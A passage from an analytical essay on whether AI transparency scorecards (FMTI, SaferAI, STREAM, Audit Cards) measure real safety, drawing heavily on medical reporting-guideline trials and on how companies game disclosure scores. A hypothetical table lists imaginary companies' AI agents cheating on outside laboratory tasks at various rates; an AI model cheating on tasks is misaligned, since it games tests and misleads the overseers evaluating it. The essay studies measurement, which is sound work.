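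| Concealment | Authors' answers | 55% of 98 | 96% |
| Blinding of those who assess outcomes | Authors' answers | 83% of 98 | 79% |
| Blinding of data analysts | Authors' answers | 96% of 98 | 50% |
| Blinding of patients | Authors' answers | 26% of 98 | 20% |
| Concealment | Danish protocols | 96 of 102 | 16% |

The first three percentages assume that whatever a paper reported had really happened.

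The figures for concealment do not necessarily contradict each other. Only one of the 96 Danish protocols described inadequate concealment, and 80 were as unclear as the papers, so the true share of those trials with adequate concealment could be anything from 16% to 99%. Looser criteria for adequacy raised the protocol figure to 40%. The 96% from authors is probably too high, since they knew which answer would reflect well on them and nobody checked it against a record. For AI, the Danish result suggests that a second company document may omit just as much as the first.

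How much an omission reveals also depends on the safeguard. When a paper didn't say whether patients were blind to their treatment, they usually weren't, perhaps because investigators who make a placebo tend to mention it. Allocation concealment is an administrative detail that authors can easily leave out even when they did it. If developers behave similarly, a model report that doesn't mention testing by an outside laboratory is decent evidence that there was none, but readers can infer little about how carefully a developer tested from a report that omits the number of attempts per question.

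EvalEval, the coalition behind the Evaluation Cards, takes a harsher view. Its guide for journalists calls an undisclosed detail "a claim deliberately not made". The radiotherapy trials are a good counterexample, because the researchers did not report safeguards that would have made their trials look better.

The opposite error is to report something that never happened. According to *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals*, only about 7% of the trials described as randomised in those journals met the criteria for genuine randomisation. An earlier group had contacted authors from 77 such trials and found that two were genuine. Other assessments had relied on what the papers claimed, and some of those concluded that the number of genuine trials was rising. A disclosure score would have been wrong in the same way, because it gives the point for stating that a trial was randomised.

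### Whether better-reported trials are better trials

These comparisons concern single items. Huwiler-Müntener and colleagues (2002) tested a total score in *Quality of reporting of randomized trials as a measure of methodologic quality*. They used a 25-item scale based on CONSORT to score 60 papers on placebo-controlled trials, divided the papers into three groups by score, and looked at three signs of sound methods.

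| Reporting | Trials | Median score | Adequate concealment | Adequate blinding | Patients analysed as assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 23 | 9 | At most 1 trial | 70% | 39% |
| High | 18 | 18 | 44% | 89% | 72% |

The researchers judged each trial's methods from the same paper they scored for reporting, so a badly reported trial had little chance of getting credit for what its investigators did. Allocation concealment, for example, was unclear in 22 of the 23 low-scoring papers. This may explain why better-reported trials appeared to have better methods. Comparing only papers that make clear which method the investigators used avoids this circularity. The median reporting score was 15.0 for the 33 trials in which investigators analysed patients in the group first assigned, and 14.5 for the 14 in which they analysed patients by the treatment received. That is practically no difference,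 although 47 papers are too few to rule out a modest one.

Other studies have given mixed results. Soares and colleagues cite a study in which researchers compared the papers from 63 breast cancer trials with information from the principal investigators and concluded that faulty reporting did reflect faulty methods. In *Quality of radiotherapy reporting in randomized controlled trials of prostate cancer*, trials that adequately reported the treatment were less likely to show bias in reporting side effects, but not in reporting whether the treatment worked.

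More recently, *Characteristics and research waste of immunotherapy randomized clinical trials* classed 62 of 74 published trials as adequately reported, but found that 37 of the 74 had at least one avoidable design flaw. Even if all 12 badly reported trials were flawed, at least 25 of the 62 adequately reported ones (40%) were too. Good reporting lets readers find such flaws, but readers who see only the score will miss them.

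### Claims an outsider could check

Nobody appears to have repeated Soares and colleagues' radiotherapy study for AI, because the protocols and test logs belong to the companies. Two researchers have instead asked whether outsiders could check what developers say.

In *From Claim to Check*, a paper at ICML 2026, Chaudhury used a six-field rubric to assess whether someone could reproduce 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only what the developer released with each claim. Only 21% were directly verifiable. The others failed mostly because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or outsiders couldn't get access to what they would need to repeat it. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. With 61 claims, the 95% interval around the 21% runs from about 13% to 33%, even if the claims were a random sample.

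In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale aligned with OECD AI policy. The ratings measure how well the documents support each claim, which is a less demanding test than whether an outsider could reproduce it.

| Rating | All claims | Safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 38.1% | 26.3% |
| In between | 41.8% | 45.6% |
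| Unsubstantiated | 20.1% | 28.1% |

The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many models. The 38.1% therefore mixes developers' statements about their own models with an outside tester's results, and the share for developers alone could well be lower. Mahule's interval of 33.5% to 42.8% is also probably too narrow. It almost exactly matches an interval that treats all 412 claims as independent, but they come from 92 documents, and a developer who supports one claim carefully is likely to support others. If claims from the same document correlated at 0.2, the interval would be roughly 32% to 44%.

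Neither audit measured whether the claims are true. For example, OpenAI tested its model o3 on virology questions. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* says that the test had 350 questions, that the model had to pick a single answer to each, and that all the models scored above a human average of 40%. The wording is clear, but the questions are private and OpenAI doesn't fully describe how it ran the test. The claim would probably fail Chaudhury's standard, even though it may be accurate. Conversely, a developer could publish its questions, prompts and code together with a wrong score. Readers could then verify the claim, but they would learn it was false only if somebody reran the test.

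Checking a report by rerunning or inspecting the work takes skill and access that outsiders often lack. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that privacy and consumer protection agencies lack the AI expertise to investigate misleading disclosures about training data, and that governments shouldn't require disclosures without also setting up a way to verify them. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don’t Trust the Process*, add that developers may be tempted to overstate performance, which is easier when companies cite trade secrets, privacy and security to limit outsiders' access.

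### The virology test that showed no progress

An accurately reported result can also mislead. In OpenAI's version of the virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 tied at 59%, but in the harder format that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Several items in STREAM, the checklist for chemical and biological tests, are relevant to this case.

| What the item asks for | Would it have revealed the problem? |
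|---|---|
| Question format, scoring and departures from the usual method | Partly. OpenAI named the format, but the recommended one wasn't yet public |
| Results under alternative conditions | Yes, if the alternative had been the harder format |
| Uncertainty of the scores | Not directly, but it would have shown that the tie was imprecise |
| The score that would rule a dangerous ability in or out | Probably, because it would have raised the question of what 59% meant |

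The second item is the most promising, but a developer could meet it by running the test with and without web browsing, which would have shown nothing about the format. No item requires a developer to try the specific alternative that would change the conclusion, and the people writing a checklist could hardly know in advance which alternative that is.

The item on scores that rule an ability in or out might have helped in a different way. Every model OpenAI tested, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average. A developer that had to state what score would be reassuring might have noticed that the test could no longer provide reassurance. OpenAI did describe another of its biology tests as "reaching saturation".

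The item on uncertainty also complicates the usual interpretation of the case. With 350 questions and two independent scores of 59%, the 95% margin on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.59 \times 0.41}{350}} \approx 0.073$$

or about 7 points either way. The margin on the 9-point gap in the harder format is about the same if that version has a similar number of questions. So o3 was very likely better than o1, but the contrast between a gap of 0 and a gap of 9 could be partly chance. The margins would be smaller if both models tended to miss the same questions. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format had reached its ceiling, which is plausible, though they also note that OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

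A developer could earn credit for reporting uncertainty without giving the relevant margin of error. OpenAI warns that its own intervals can be too narrow because they capture how much a model's answers vary between attempts at the same question, but not how much the result depends on the choice of questions.

Mixed formats can cause problems for careful outsiders too. Reed and colleagues added human scores to a chart of Google's results to show how much a baseline helps, but the people had taken the harder version of the virology test and Gemini the easier one, which makes Gemini look better by comparison. Reed and colleagues disclose this beside the chart.

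The discrepancy was discovered because SecureBio, which made the test, ran both models itself. SecureBio has since tested at least one model before its release, and reported that the model scored higher on the virology questions than any other it had tried.

### Credit for promises and for admissions

Checklist designers mostly acknowledge this limit. McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote STREAM, say that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are highly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to notice. They add that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

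Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, go further in separating the quality of reporting from the quality of testing. They scored 20 reports on AI evaluations from 0 to 2 on nine subjects, such as who the testers were and what access they had. A report that states that nobody reviewed the work, and justifies this, gets the full 2 points for review. This is a fair way to score honesty, but somebody who sees only the 2 could easily conclude that there was a thorough review. The average scores of four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, a wide range for one company. The quality of its testing probably varied less than its reporting did.

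SaferAI scores promises, which a company may not keep. Stelling and colleagues score only whether a commitment is present, so a company can earn a high mark even if its danger thresholds are too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or if it promises an outside audit and then chooses an auditor without the necessary expertise. Judging the quality of a commitment would require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work.

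Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example of poor follow-through because it released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. A draft of xAI's framework also included specific capability thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4. According to AI Lab Watch, which Stelling and colleagues cite, Grok 4's abilities in cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

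xAI scored 16% overall with SaferAI, slightly below the median. On risk modelling, which means working out how harm could come about, its 31% was second only to Meta. The score would presumably have been higher if xAI had kept the thresholds and ignored them, since SaferAI's scorers read only the framework. SaferAI also gives fewer points for "we may consider" than for "we will". That makes sense if the aim is to hold companies to their word, but it penalises a company that is honest about not having decided yet.

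Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a score can also be too low, because a company may manage risks better internally than its framework suggests. They reply that companies should document these practices publicly. That is reasonable, but it defends the score as a measure of documentation, not of practice.

Outsiders can easily check some promises, such as a promise to publish a model card on the day a model comes out. A scorecard could list these promises separately and record which ones the company kept. That would have taken almost no effort and would have caught the Grok 4 case.

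### Whether the scores predict anything

No published study appears to have tested whether AI companies with higher disclosure scores later have fewer incidents or do better in independent tests. Stelling and colleagues write that bringing a typical company up to the best current practice could make AI substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction", which nobody has yet tested.

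One outcome such a study could use is how often a company's AI agents cheat on tasks set by an outside laboratory. Suppose a laboratory measured this for four imaginary companies.

| Imaginary company | Disclosure score | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5% |
| B | 50 | 10% (larger model) and 60% (smaller model) |
| C | 40 | 1% |
| D | 20 | 50% |

The rank correlation between a high disclosure score and a low cheating rate is 0.4 if the larger model represents company B and zero if the smaller one does. With only four companies, a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in 24. B's two models differ more than A's and D's do, so a single score per company couldn't predict how a particular model behaves.

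A proper study would therefore score model reports and not companies. Scorers would have to finish before anyone knew the outcome, and the same outside laboratory would have to test every model in the same way. The number of models $n$ needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of $r$ is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

Detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes 29 models, and detecting one of 0.3 takes 85. The FMTI's 13 companies would be enough only if the correlation were about 0.7, which would be unusually strong. In practice more models are needed, because models from the same developer resemble one another.

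Comparing each model with its developer's previous one would remove some of this problem. If reports became much fuller from one model to the next at several companies, researchers could check whether the models with fuller reports also did better in testing than their predecessors. Lasting differences between companies, such as size or culture, could not explain that result. The study should also publish results for each item, since the one item that matters could be hidden in a total.

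Cheating is only loosely related to what a disclosure score measures, because a developer can describe its training data in full and still produce a model that cheats. A closer equivalent of the radiotherapy study would compare model reports with the developers' internal records. Some government institutes already receive details of tests that companies don't publish. For each item that a report leaves out, an institute could record whether the developer had done the work, and publish only the totals. The totals would show how often "not reported" means "not done" in AI, without revealing anything sensitive.

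### When candid companies look worse

Safety is largely about avoiding incidents, but public incident counts can be a misleading outcome measure because the public learns about many incidents only if the developer discloses them. Suppose a candid company has 10 incidents in a year and discloses 80% of them, while a secretive one has 20 and discloses 20%. The public record would show eight incidents for the candid company and four for the secretive one, so the candid company would look twice as dangerous even though it had half as many incidents.

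If $T$ is the true number of incidents, $d$ is the share that becomes public and $S$ is the disclosure score, the number on record is $R = T \times d$, and

$$\text{cov}(S, \ln R) = \text{cov}(S, \ln T) + \text{cov}(S, \ln d)$$

If companies with high scores are safer, they have fewer incidents to record. But they are probably also more open about the incidents they do have, since the score is meant to measure openness, and this raises the number recorded. When the effect of openness is larger, higher scores go with more recorded incidents even though the companies are safer. A researcher who finds no relation between scores and recorded incidents may be seeing the two effects cancel out.

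Thorough testing has a similar effect. A developer that looks harder for failures will find more to publish, so its reports may read worse than those of a developer that barely looked. Having one laboratory test every model the same way would deal with both problems.

The study would not address a third problem, which is that developers may write more about more dangerous models. OpenAI explains in its o3 report that the model did not reach the company's "High" threshold for any tracked risk and therefore did not trigger a separate report on safeguards. A more capable model would have triggered one, and its public documentation might then have been more complete. Across many models, fuller disclosure could correlate with greater danger for this reason alone, so the study would also have to compare models of similar ability.

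California's requirement that large developers report critical safety incidents to the state could eventually provide a better count, because a company that breaks the rule risks a penalty. The count will still depend partly on how hard each company looks for incidents, since it can't report those it doesn't notice.

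## Experiments that give authors or reviewers a checklist

Checklist designers want to improve documents as well as score them, since authors who know what to report should leave less out. Comparing authors who use a checklist with those who don't doesn't reliably show whether this works, because careful authors may be more willing to use one. Medical journals have therefore run randomised trials, in which chance decides which papers get the checklist.

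### Forms and reminders

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) randomised 1,689 papers on animal experiments submitted to the journal PLOS ONE (*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*). Authors in one group got an email telling them to complete the ARRIVE checklist and give the page number for each item before review could start. The other papers went through the usual process. PLOS ONE accepted 672 of the papers, and trained scorers who didn't know which group a paper was in checked these for 38 items. Two people scored each paper, and a third settled any disagreements.

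The main outcome was the share of papers that reported every item, which was zero in both groups. One omission among 38 items was enough to fail a paper, so the results for single items are more informative. Only one item, the description of the animals' living conditions, rose significantly, from 52.1% to 74.1% of papers. But 29 of the 38 rose at least a little while six fell, and the average rise was about 2.5 percentage points, so the request may have had a small general effect.

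Authors can easily look up living conditions, such as food and lighting. The share of papers that reported blinded assessment of the results stayed at 19%. Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the papers, so authors could give a page number for information that wasn't in the paper.

Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, tested a checklist tailored to each paper's type of trial. Authors revising a paper for one of 46 journals registered on a website, which randomised 324 papers. One group got the tailored CONSORT checklist and a tool for drawing a flow diagram of the patients, while the other got only the diagram tool. Pairs of scorers who didn't know which group each paper was in then looked for ten important items that authors often neglect, plus five for each special type of trial. Papers in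 the checklist group reported 51% of the items and the others 47%, a difference of 4 points (95% confidence interval −2 to 10). The estimate was less precise than planned because the team could analyse only 197 papers. Most of the rest were not reports of randomised trials, although editors and authors had registered them as such.

Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) ran two trials, reported in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, in which they emailed peer reviewers a list of ten items to check and to request if missing. In both trials, two scorers independently checked each published paper without knowing which group it was in.

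| Papers | Randomised | Published and scored | Adherence with reminder | Adherence without | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial results, seven journals | 510 | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Trial protocols, BMJ Open | 245 | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |

Reviewers may have ignored the email, or they may have made the requests and authors ignored those. The published papers can't show which.

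The average difference across these two trials and Hopewell and colleagues' trial, weighted by precision, is 2.4 points, with an interval from about −1 to 6. The average is rough because the interventions differed, but it makes a ten-point benefit from a form or reminder look unlikely.

All of these interventions came after authors had written their papers. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, instead randomised 130 authors who had just begun writing. Half received a Word template with the guideline's items and links to good examples built in, and half received only a recommendation of which guideline to use. Only 37 authors sent in an analysable finished paper. Two scorers who didn't know which group each paper came from judged that papers written with the template fully reported 57% of items,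 compared with 50% for the others. The difference of 6.9 points has an interval from −4.6 to 18.4, so the template could be quite useful or useless.

### Journals that endorse CONSORT

Comparisons between journals suggest a much larger benefit. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, 2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT had better reporting than other journals on 25 of 27 outcomes, five of them significantly at the 1% level. Papers in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe adequately how investigators concealed the next patient's treatment (99% interval 25% to 161%). The gap in total scores was 0.68 standard deviations (99% interval 0.38 to 0.98), while the difference that Hopewell and colleagues found amounts to about 0.2.

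The two figures measure slightly different things, because all the journals in Hopewell and colleagues' trial already endorsed CONSORT. The trial therefore measured the effect of a form beyond that of endorsement. Endorsement can't have had much effect at those journals, though, because the papers still reported only about half of the items.

None of the evaluations that Turner and colleagues combined was a randomised trial, and journals that endorse CONSORT probably differ from others in many ways. They may reject more papers, employ statisticians or attract better-funded researchers. Suppose that half of all journals are selective, that their papers report 70% of the items while papers in other journals report 50%, and that endorsement has no effect on reporting. If 80% of the selective journals and 30% of the others endorse CONSORT, papers in endorsing journals will report 64.5% of the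 items on average and papers elsewhere 54.4%, a gap of about 10 points that comes entirely from which journals chose to endorse.

Some evidence suggests that such differences are real. Speich and colleagues found better reporting in journals with a high impact factor, and the reminder made no clear difference there either. Turner and colleagues also compared journals before and after they endorsed CONSORT. This removes the effect of lasting differences between journals, but reporting may have been improving anyway. *The present and future of peer review*, a review of research on the subject, describes this as a general problem with before-and-after studies, because many things in publishing change at once.

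Turner and colleagues accept that differences between journals and over time could have influenced their results. They also disclose that three of the five authors led the development of CONSORT. However, they may have underestimated the benefit of enforcing the guideline, because they counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT even if it only recommended it in its instructions to authors. According to *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals*, a review by Stevens and colleagues found the link between endorsement and completeness of reporting inconclusive for nine reporting guidelines.

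### A person who reads the text

*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) randomised 129 papers at the Spanish journal Medicina Clínica to four groups. All had the usual two clinical reviewers. In one group the reviewers also got a letter suggesting a reporting guideline, in another a statistician also reviewed the paper, a third group had both, and the fourth had neither. Two scorers who didn't know the groups rated 36 aspects of each paper from 1 to 5, before and after revision. Adding a statistician raised the total score by 5.5 points (4.3 to 6.7), and the letter raised it by 0.9 (−0.3 to 2.1). The letter may have failed because reviewers ignored it, as the journal never asked them whether they had used the guideline.

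A statistician knows much more than a checklist contains, so this result doesn't show that checking items helps. In *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (2011), Cobo, Cortés and colleagues randomised 92 papers at the same journal, 51 of them to an extra review. In that review, a senior statistician compared the paper with the relevant guideline and asked its authors for whatever was missing, making about 13 requests per paper. Three junior statisticians then rated each paper's overall quality from 1 to 5. The extra review raised the rating by 0.25 (−0.05 to 0.54). Four papers assigned to the other group also received the extra review, and grouping papers by the reviews they actually had gives an increase of 0.33 (0.03 to 0.63).

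The three raters were not supposed to know which papers had received the extra review, but they guessed correctly for 62% of them, perhaps because the new sentences echoed the guideline. They may have favoured those papers without meaning to. Their individual ratings also agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.46.

Authors followed the guideline-based requests less fully than those from ordinary reviewers. Some requests probably came too late. Of the 85 papers that the statistician checked against STROBE, 81 received a request about sample size, and an author who never planned the sample size can't justify it afterwards. Similarly, a developer that didn't record how many attempts its model had at each question couldn't report the number later.

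*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial with 24 papers submitted to BMJ Open. All the papers came with a completed CONSORT checklist, but on average they adequately reported only about 4.6 of eight core items. For a random half, a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well compared the checklist with the text and wrote specific requests, with examples of good answers. Two senior researchers who didn't know which papers were in which group scored the revised versions. Papers that had received the requests adequately reported 1.43 more items than the others (0.31 to 2.58), or about 18 percentage points.

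The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were only 24 papers. The journal rejected six of them, so Blanco and colleagues estimated what those would have scored after revision. The effect disappears under the assumptions least favourable to the intervention, though they consider those assumptions highly unlikely. The scorers looked only at the eight items the student had checked, so we don't know whether the rest of each paper improved.

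One form, an online writing aid, did work very well, at least in a classroom. Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool*, gave 41 students real trial protocols and four hours to write six parts of a methods section. For three of the parts, chosen at random, the tool listed the details to include and showed an example. Two researchers, who didn't know which parts were written with the tool, scored completeness by looking for keywords chosen in advance. Scores averaged 7.1 out of 10 with the tool and 5.0 without it, a difference of 2.1 (1.5 to 2.7).

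The next table shows each effect divided by the typical spread of scores in that trial, so that trials with different scales can be compared. It leaves out the trial at PLOS ONE, whose main outcome wasn't a score.

| Trial | What the papers got | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Speich and colleagues, protocols | Reminder to reviewers | 0.03 (−0.27 to 0.32) |
| Cobo and colleagues, 2007 | Letter suggesting a guideline | 0.05 (−0.02 to 0.11) |
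| Speich and colleagues, results | Reminder to reviewers | 0.13 (−0.12 to 0.38) |
| Hopewell and colleagues | Tailored checklist for authors | 0.20 (−0.10 to 0.50) |
| Cobo and colleagues, 2011 | Statistician's check against a guideline | 0.25 (−0.05 to 0.53) |
| Cobo and colleagues, 2007 | Extra review by a statistician | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.35) |
| Struthers and colleagues | Template for authors | 0.39 (−0.26 to 1.05) |
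| Blanco and colleagues | Expert's check and specific requests | 0.99 (0.21 to 1.78) |
| Barnes and colleagues | Writing tool, in a supervised session | 1.48 (1.06 to 1.91) |

Having a person check the text probably helps more than a form, but the evidence is weaker than some researchers suggest. Speich and colleagues write that expert checking produced a strong improvement in the 2011 and 2020 trials. But Cobo and colleagues themselves called the 2011 effect "smaller than hypothesised and not definitively demonstrated", and it is hardly larger than the effect of Hopewell and colleagues' form. The best evidence is the 2007 trial, which tested the statistician and the letter on the same papers, although that statistician wasn't working from a checklist.

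The 2016 meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines the letter from 2007 and the statistician's check from 2011 as "use of a checklist", which makes the distinction between them harder to see. It finds no clear effect (0.19 standard deviations, −0.22 to 0.61).

The two interventions with the largest effects, one delivered by a person and the other by a form, both gave authors an example and exact instructions on which details to supply. The PLOS ONE email asked only for page numbers, so specific instructions may matter as much as who gives them. The students were also in a supervised session with nothing else to do, and the scorers looked for much the same details that the tool had listed. When Struthers and colleagues sent a similar aid to authors working on their own, most never sent back a paper. Having someone check the text gives authors a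 reason to follow the instructions, because they know an omission will be noticed.

The checker may not need to be very senior. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* reports that early-career researchers with some training and a tool based on CONSORT detected poor reporting more accurately than journals' usual process did. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and it didn't measure what authors then changed.

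Among AI scorecards, the FMTI comes closest to Blanco and colleagues' method because it sends companies their draft scores. But it does this for every company, so there is no comparison group. This kind of feedback also takes a lot of time. The student spent an average of 87 minutes on eight items, and at that pace the FMTI's 100 items would take about 18 hours per company.

### A language model as the checker

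Software could do this checking much more cheaply. Authors who submit a paper to NeurIPS, a large AI conference, complete a checklist. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) offered authors a language-model assistant that checked whether their papers met the checklist. Authors volunteered 234 papers.

In a survey afterwards, over 70% of authors said the assistant was useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or their checklist answers. The most common complaints were that it was inaccurate (20 of 52) or too strict (14 of 52). Goldberg and colleagues also found signs that it had helped to improve some submissions, but they don't claim to have proved that it caused the changes. The volunteers may have been unusually keen to revise, and there was no randomly chosen control group. Goldberg and colleagues could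 have created one fairly easily by giving the assistant to a random half of the volunteers before the deadline and to the rest afterwards.

Authors can also improve a checklist answer without improving the paper. If the assistant objects that an author hasn't justified running an experiment only once, the author can run it again and report how much the results vary, which helps readers. Or the author can leave the paper unchanged and write a better excuse in the checklist, such as that each run takes a month.

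If authors invent an excuse, the assistant is unlikely to detect it. It can compare an answer with the paper but has no access to the laboratory's records, so a specific false statement that fits the text could pass more easily than an honest but vague one. A human checker with only the paper would have the same difficulty. Asking for the code or logs would make lying harder, but authors would have to share more and someone would have to read it.

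### Better cards and more downloads

Some of the evidence that model cards affect downloads comes from an experiment in *What's documented in AI?*. Liang, Rajani and colleagues chose 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had little or no documentation. One of the team, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team then compared the models' weekly downloads with those of similar models that still had sparse cards or none.

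The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the models with new cards:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{new cards}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{comparison}}$$

For example, if average weekly downloads rose from 1,000 to 1,200 for models with new cards and from 1,000 to 1,100 for the others, the estimated effect would be 100 downloads a week. This estimate is right only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the new cards. One batch of cards went up just before Thanksgiving 2022, when fewer people were downloading models. The subtraction removes a shared dip, but Liang and colleagues suspect the holiday still made the effect look smaller because fewer people were around to respond to a better card.

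More downloads don't necessarily mean that people understood the models better, because a long card may just make a model look more professional. A card that explains a model's weaknesses clearly should also help some people realise that the model doesn't suit their purpose, so a good card could reduce downloads.

### Whether readers understand more

The medical trials have a similar gap. They measured adherence or a rating of the paper, and none tested whether doctors could use the papers better. In *Adherence to reporting guidelines increases the number of citations*, Vilaró, Cortés and colleagues followed up the two randomised trials at Medicina Clínica and counted how often other researchers later cited the papers. Citations at least depend on people outside the trial, but researchers can cite a paper they have misunderstood.

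Testing whether a checklist helps readers understand model reports would be fairly simple. Researchers could write two versions of a report from the same test records, one with a checklist and one without, and randomly give each reader one version. They would then ask questions with known answers, such as whether the results show that a model is better than its predecessor or rule out a dangerous ability. If 60% of readers answered a question correctly with the ordinary version and 75% with the checklist version, about 150 readers per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

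One pair of reports wouldn't be enough, because the result might depend on the particular model or writer. With a dozen pairs, researchers could also score every version for disclosure and check whether larger gains in score go with larger gains in correct answers. Readers should have limited time, as they do at work, because added pages can raise a report's score while making the important result harder to find.

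## What organisations do once they are scored

Authors in the journal trials had little reason to care about their adherence scores, because nobody was going to publish the scores next to their names. AI companies know that a scorecard will rank them publicly, and they often know the items in advance, so they have a reason to change what they write and perhaps what they do.

Social scientists described this problem long before AI scorecards existed. In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about the money supply, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later paraphrased Goodhart's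 law in its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power examined how organisations respond to inspection. Auditors check records and internal controls and seldom watch the work, so an organisation under audit learns to produce good records. Some organisations set up a compliance office that satisfies the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In others, staff reorganise their work around whatever the auditors can check.

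### Three ways to earn a point

Suppose an item asks how much energy a developer used to train its model. A developer that hasn't earned the point has three ways to get it:

- **New disclosure:** it publishes the figure for the first time.
- **Relocation:** it has already published the figure in an appendix, and copies it to where the scorers will look.
- **Box-ticking:** it writes that it takes energy use seriously and works with efficient suppliers, and the scorers accept this.

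New disclosure, relocation and box-ticking each raise the score by one point. Readers learn the most from new disclosure and nothing from box-ticking. Moving information out of an appendix helps readers who would have missed it there, but it makes no new information public.

Scorers can withhold points for token answers. In its 2025 report for the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), AI21 Labs wrote that its computing suppliers have sustainability and carbon offset programmes, but the company earned none of the points for environmental impact.

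### What raised the FMTI scores

The FMTI's average rose from 37 to 58 between its first two editions, although the items and the standards for meeting them stayed the same. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) attribute 14.2 points of the rise to new information that companies released. The remaining points, roughly 7, had other causes, including a change in which companies were scored.

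Some of the new information was substantial. For example, the developer Writer disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days and used 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. Other disclosures raised scores more than they should have. Three developers said that they used no workers from outside their own organisation to produce training data. The average score on the seven labour items was 50% for all 14 developers and 36% for the other 11, so each of these three apparently got all seven points for that one statement.

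AI21 Labs is the best case for separating new disclosure from the relocation of already public information, because the team scored the same model, Jurassic-2, in both editions. The company's score rose from 25 to 75. About half of the 75 points came from new information, so around 38 came from information that was public before the second round began, 13 more than the company's total in 2023. AI21 Labs may have published some of this information between the two editions, but the switch to company-written reports probably also contributed to the increase.

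The early rules also made it possible to earn points without disclosing much. The team usually rounded up answers that deserved about half a point, and it gave points to companies that explicitly said they did not share information on an item. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the journal version of the first edition's paper, warns that developers could exploit both practices. Wan and colleagues later conceded that answers such as "text generation" had earned points even though they "were not useful". Nobody has published a count of such points, so their share of the 2024 average is unknown.

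| What companies did | Edition | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Writer published its energy use | 2024 | New disclosure |
| Three developers said they used no outside data workers | 2024 | New disclosure, counted about seven times |
| IBM put its risk test results in its FMTI report instead of pointing to its technical report | 2025 | Relocation |
| Companies described capabilities as broadly as "text generation" | 2023 and 2024 | Box-ticking, which the 2025 rules no longer reward |
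| Companies said that they did not share the information | 2023 and 2024 | Mostly box-ticking |
| Companies named a supplier that holds the information | 2025 | A small new disclosure that doesn't answer the question |
| Companies revised their answers after seeing draft scores | 2025 | A mixture |

Even a detailed answer can cover the wrong model. The passage from IBM's answer that Wan and colleagues quote gives scores for seven kinds of harm, but the scores are for Granite 3.0, and the index scored IBM for Granite 3.3.

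The last row of the table matters most for the 2025 ranking. The exchange over draft scores raised the average by 9.7 points, or about one point for every two answers that companies updated. AI21 Labs gained the most, from 47 to 66. Without the exchange, it would have been about level with Anthropic's final score of 46. Wan and colleagues don't say how many of these points came from new facts and how many from clearer wording. They could settle this by publishing each answer before and after the exchange.

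Writing its own report also seems to raise a company's score considerably. The seven companies that wrote their own averaged 54 points in 2025, and the six whose reports the team compiled averaged 25. Some of this gap exists because more open companies are more willing to write a report. Wan and colleagues checked this with six items that a company can meet only by releasing something publicly, such as model weights or a change log. Companies that wrote reports met 4.6 of these on average, and the others met 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller, which suggests that a good part of the difference in total scores comes from writing the report, though six items are too few to say how much.

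A company can also respond to scoring by declining to take part. Fourteen developers wrote reports in 2024 and seven did in 2025. Of the companies that declined, one told the team that it was not an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to businesses, and a third that its staff were too busy. The team still scored six important companies that didn't write reports, but Microsoft, whose 2024 score was close to the average, declined and received no score. If companies can avoid a bad score by declining, those that expect to score worst have the most reason to decline.

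### EleutherAI's critique and the best reply to it

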